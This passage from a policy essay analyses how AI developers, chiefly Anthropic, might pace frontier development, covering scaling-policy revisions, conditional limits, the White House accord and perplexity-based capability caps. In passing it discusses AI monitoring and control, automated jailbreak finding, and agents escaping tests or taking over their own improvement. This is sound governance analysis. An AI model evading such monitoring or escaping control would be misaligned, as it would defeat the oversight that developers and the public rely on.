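Critics also doubt Anthropic's motive for wanting to slow the race. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that the company is winning that race and preparing to go public, and he objects to letting the industry police itself. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, has condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build its own successors, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

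Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Any company could say that, so Anthropic's conduct is better evidence. On 30 November it said it had paused the general release of new advanced models to let safety and security measures keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A reckless company would be unlikely to do this just before selling shares. However, pausing releases does not by itself stop a company from using its unreleased models to develop better ones.

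### Keeping fixed limits

In its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Outsiders can check a fixed limit like this fairly easily. Without one, managers have to decide before every release whether the risk is acceptable, and they will be tempted to decide that it is when customers and investors are waiting for the product.

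Anthropic gave up the pledge in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that the overall risk depends on every developer. If a careful developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

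A pause by a safety-focused developer makes the world less safe only if it makes the other developers more dangerous, for example because they gain customers and speed up, or because they lose access to the careful company's research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If one developer stops and the others carry on as before, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9², or 19%. Each remaining developer's risk would have to rise from 10% to nearly 15% to cancel that benefit. That could happen, but nobody has shown that it would.

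The argument is even weaker for smaller accidents. If a developer withholds an agent that might break into other companies' computers, it prevents any break-ins by that agent, regardless of what rivals do. Deliberate misuse is different, because a criminal turned away by one company can try another company's model.

There is little evidence for or against a long pause. Anthropic says the situation it fears has not yet arisen, so its pledge to pause was still untested when the company dropped it. Shorter delays have done developers little harm, as OpenAI found when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A fixed limit on use can hurt the developer more and achieve less. Anthropic lost Pentagon business when it refused to drop two contract terms, and the Pentagon turned to other suppliers.

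The change also showed how easily a company can abandon its own promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", though he thought it better to do so openly than to break them quietly later. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider's personal defence of the change, argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That is a fair point, but it means the original limit was never entirely fixed. A limit would be more credible if someone outside the company had to approve any change.

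### Making limits depend on rivals

Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to meet something like the stricter standard only in the circumstances set out in an appendix to the policy. The last row of this table describes a case that the appendix leaves out.

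| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue convincingly that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' safety, and to delay until it can |
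| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A less careful competitor is level or close behind | No promise to delay, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause |

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms may both race merely because each expects the other to. The second promise, that Anthropic will match a rival's precautions, gives a careful rival less to fear from taking them. Unlike an unconditional pledge, it also doesn't give a careless rival a lead.

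However, one careless company is enough to release Anthropic from its promise. If Anthropic had four such competitors and each had an independent 80% chance of being demonstrably careful, all four would meet the condition only 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the time. Anthropic also has to judge its rivals' safety from outside, and it admits that it will often lack the information to do so. An honest or self-serving mistake about a rival could therefore also release it from the promise.

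The definition of "highly capable" narrows the first two promises further. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The definition is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, to two years' worth in one, and automated research plausibly caused much of the increase. In July Anthropic clarified that the second test measures the overall pace of progress. If other sources of progress dried up and AI research tools only kept the pace constant, the test would not be met, even if progress would have been far slower without the tools.

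Other revisions in 2026 dealt with who checks the company's judgement. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If the report justifies going ahead largely by citing the risks that competitors already create, it must be approved by both Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of the directors. Since April the trust has also been able to demand an outside review. These checks make a self-serving decision harder, but they do not give Anthropic better information about its rivals.

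Anthropic has recently been more cautious than the appendix requires. It delayed training and paused releases in November, when it and OpenAI were nearly level. The policy has explicitly allowed such pauses since April but leaves them to the company's discretion, so a future chief executive could decide not to pause under the same policy.

### Making control faster and cheaper

If a careful developer cuts its safety work from ten weeks to two, a rival that skips this work gains at most two weeks. The developer can do this without the rival's agreement, and the rival may even adopt the faster method if that method also catches faults that annoy its customers.

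In February 2026 Anthropic set out to find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders who look for them in its reward programme. The goal covered filters against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic expected to reach it by 1 January 2027 and did so on 6 October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. It compared a largely automated system with outsiders' results on its biological weapons filters between April and September. Anthropic assessed its own result, and a system that finds weaknesses does not necessarily repair them. Still, a company can run such a system at any time, whereas a public contest takes months.

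Reducing the computing power that monitoring takes would help in the same way. OpenAI's monitoring takes about 20% extra computing power. If OpenAI halved that, a fully monitored programme would do 91% as much work as an unmonitored one, up from 83%, and a rival would gain about half as much by skipping monitoring.

There is good reason to expect less from this strategy than its supporters hope, because developers may use up its benefit by moving faster. The labs in Gan's race model do this unless a common rule limits their speed.

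Making control cheaper also won't sway an actor who wouldn't use the safeguard even if it were free. It reduces what actors gain from being reckless, but it doesn't make them care about the damage they cause.

### Giving defenders the best models first

A developer that expects dangerous abilities to spread can use the time before they do to prepare the people most likely to be harmed. In Project Glasswing, for example, Anthropic uses its models to find flaws in widely used software so that maintainers can fix them before attackers find them. This needs no cooperation from the attackers, and a fix works equally well against a criminal, a foreign spy agency or an agent that has escaped from a test.

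AI finds flaws much faster than people repair them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) reports on a critical review by VulnCheck, a security company. VulnCheck found that Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Only about 4% of the total were marked as fixed.

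Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. To clear the backlog in six months, maintainers would have to fix about 187 flaws a week, almost as many as the ledger listed as fixed in total. They would also have to keep each report secret in the meantime.

The backlog may be less alarming than it looks, because a ledger can lag behind the actual repairs and maintainers may sensibly leave minor flaws until later. VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). If these flaws are typical, attackers would exploit about 68 of the 4,866, but nobody knows in advance which ones.

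A well-staffed company can also fix flaws much faster. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 in October, more than in any full year before 2026, as Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026). Much of the world's software depends on volunteers or small teams who cannot work at that pace, and a head start helps them little if they use it up reading reports of flaws. A developer that wants to help defenders should therefore spend more on writing, testing and installing repairs, even if that means finding fewer flaws.

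### The White House accord

A developer can also try to get its rivals to slow down with it. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

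1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees all this and receives the reports.

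The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Outside audits are the part of the accord most useful to a developer worried about its rivals. If companies published the results, Anthropic could use them to judge whether competitors met the conditions in its own policy. But each company's auditors report to a committee of that company's board, which may have good reasons to keep bad news private. The accord also puts no limit on speed, so a company can satisfy all four layers and still race.

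Most of the six signatories already had a commercial reason to adopt such controls after a summer of embarrassing break-ins. Amazon, which makes the best American open-weight model, has not signed.

### Agreed limits on capability

Two months later, on 30 November, OpenAI proposed something stricter. In *People must remain in control of the future*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Companies could raise the limits as safety methods and human abilities improve, but would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

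They suggest perplexity as a shared measure, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. If the fragments that actually come next receive probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). A model that gives every correct fragment a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. If those probabilities rise to 1/2, the perplexity falls to 2.

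The measure is attractive because it gives a single number that developers can calculate with little computing power and compare, provided they use the same text and count it the same way. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the post, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He is right about the proposal as it stands, but the same could be said of most agreements before the parties negotiate the numbers.

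Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit based on it would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model far better at long tasks without making it any better at predicting text. A company at its perplexity limit could therefore keep building more powerful agents.

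Kaplan objects more to the measure used than to the idea of limits. A combination of measures, including tests of how long agents can work alone and how well people can monitor them, would be harder to game but also harder to agree on. Two close rivals have published figures on a common scale, a small step towards verifying each other's restraint.

### Could agreeing to slow down be illegal?

American competition law makes this kind of cooperation risky. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing the rate at which models improve, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Days later, on 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made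 illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026).

The subscribers will have to show that the companies made an agreement, since publicly holding the same opinion doesn't count as one. That may be hard, but the complaint has some economic logic. Customers who pay for a chatbot lose something if the companies jointly decide to improve their chatbots more slowly, and companies have often defended cartels as serving the public interest.

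The risk probably depends on what the companies agree on. Companies that share a method for testing models are setting a technical standard, which competitors do all the time. If they agree on when to release a product or how good it may be, they restrict what customers can buy. But in models such as Gan's, this second kind of agreement reduces the danger most. A company that pauses on its own does not have this problem.

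Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) reported that most of the antitrust experts it consulted opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could make it legally safer for developers to discuss audits and shared tests, but it would help less with an agreement to limit how fast they move.

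A law would avoid this difficulty, because companies that obey it would not be making a private agreement. It would also bind companies that refuse to sign any agreement. Amodei has proposed legislation based on risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. The proposal's prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, though the White House may respond coolly, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic also plans to publish its own framework on the pace of development by 15 January.

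### Who stays outside?

Even a strict American law would not apply to many of the actors that most worry careful developers. The table covers foreign states and developers that have joined no agreement, and people who download an open-weight model and run it privately.

| Measure | Foreign state or developer | User of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Staying at the frontier | Only by example | No |
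| Fixed or conditional limits | Only if it chooses to respond in kind | No |
| Cheaper control | Yes, if the method also serves its own interests | Rarely, since users can remove safeguards |
| Defenders first | Yes | Yes |
| White House accord | No | Only through what a signatory does before release |
| Agreed capability limits | Only if it joins | Only if the model's developer joins before release |
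| American law | Only through its business in the United States | Mostly through rules on developers before release |

Developers outside the United States can restrain themselves voluntarily. Moonshot filtered material about cyberattacks out of Kimi's training data, although no American agreement required it to. There is no sign that Moonshot was copying Anthropic, but it had similar reasons to worry about misuse, which a government that wants offensive cyber weapons would not have.

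Diplomacy between the United States and China has produced little so far. Amodei welcomed an American move to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could keep an accident from becoming a crisis, but it does not limit what either side builds. In early October The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down wider cooperation. A treaty on military AI would face the same obstacle as the talks on autonomous weapons, where states that wanted to stay free to use the technology blocked binding rules.

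Amodei also wants to keep American controls on chip exports, which don't require the other side's consent. They should work better against the largest AI developers than they have against Russia's drone makers, because training a leading model takes very many advanced chips in a few places. But export controls may make China less willing to cooperate on safety.

### Matching the strategy to the length of the lead

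Most of the leads in the earlier evidence were short, as with drones in Ukraine and chlorine in 1915. If an AI rival's lead is similarly short, a careful developer can keep fixed limits, because it will lose some sales but not its place in the market. Faster control also helps in this case, since saving a month matters when the whole lead is only three or four months. The argument for staying at the frontier no matter what is weaker, because a company that is a few months behind can still do good safety research and influence the law.

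Some attackers kept an advantage much longer, but mainly over people who could not protect themselves, as Syria's government did with poison gas. Hospitals with old computers may be in a similar position against AI-assisted hackers. Slowing the best American developers would help those hospitals only for a while. The hospitals need someone to repair or replace their software, so helping defenders is worthwhile however long an attacker's lead over other attackers lasts.

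A developer should plan differently if it thinks AI will soon improve itself so fast that the leader can never be caught. This resembles Tan's model, where a side gains nothing by waiting if its rival is sure to go ahead. If only one company kept a fixed limit, the limit would mainly affect who won. Anthropic's conditional promises would not help much either, because they require no delay when a careless competitor is close. Staying in front would keep the careful company in control but give its rivals a strong reason to rush. Only a limit that covered all the contenders, with inspections they could trust, would remove the reason to race.

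No drone attack, gas attack or AI release has so far produced a lasting lead, so the case for one rests on forecasts about self-improving AI. A developer unsure of those forecasts can keep fixed limits on today's models, where a delay sets it back by weeks, and press for binding rules on AI that automates its own research, where a delay might set it back much further. Anthropic's current policy is weaker than this for today's models, because its promises to delay apply only once a model is "highly capable".
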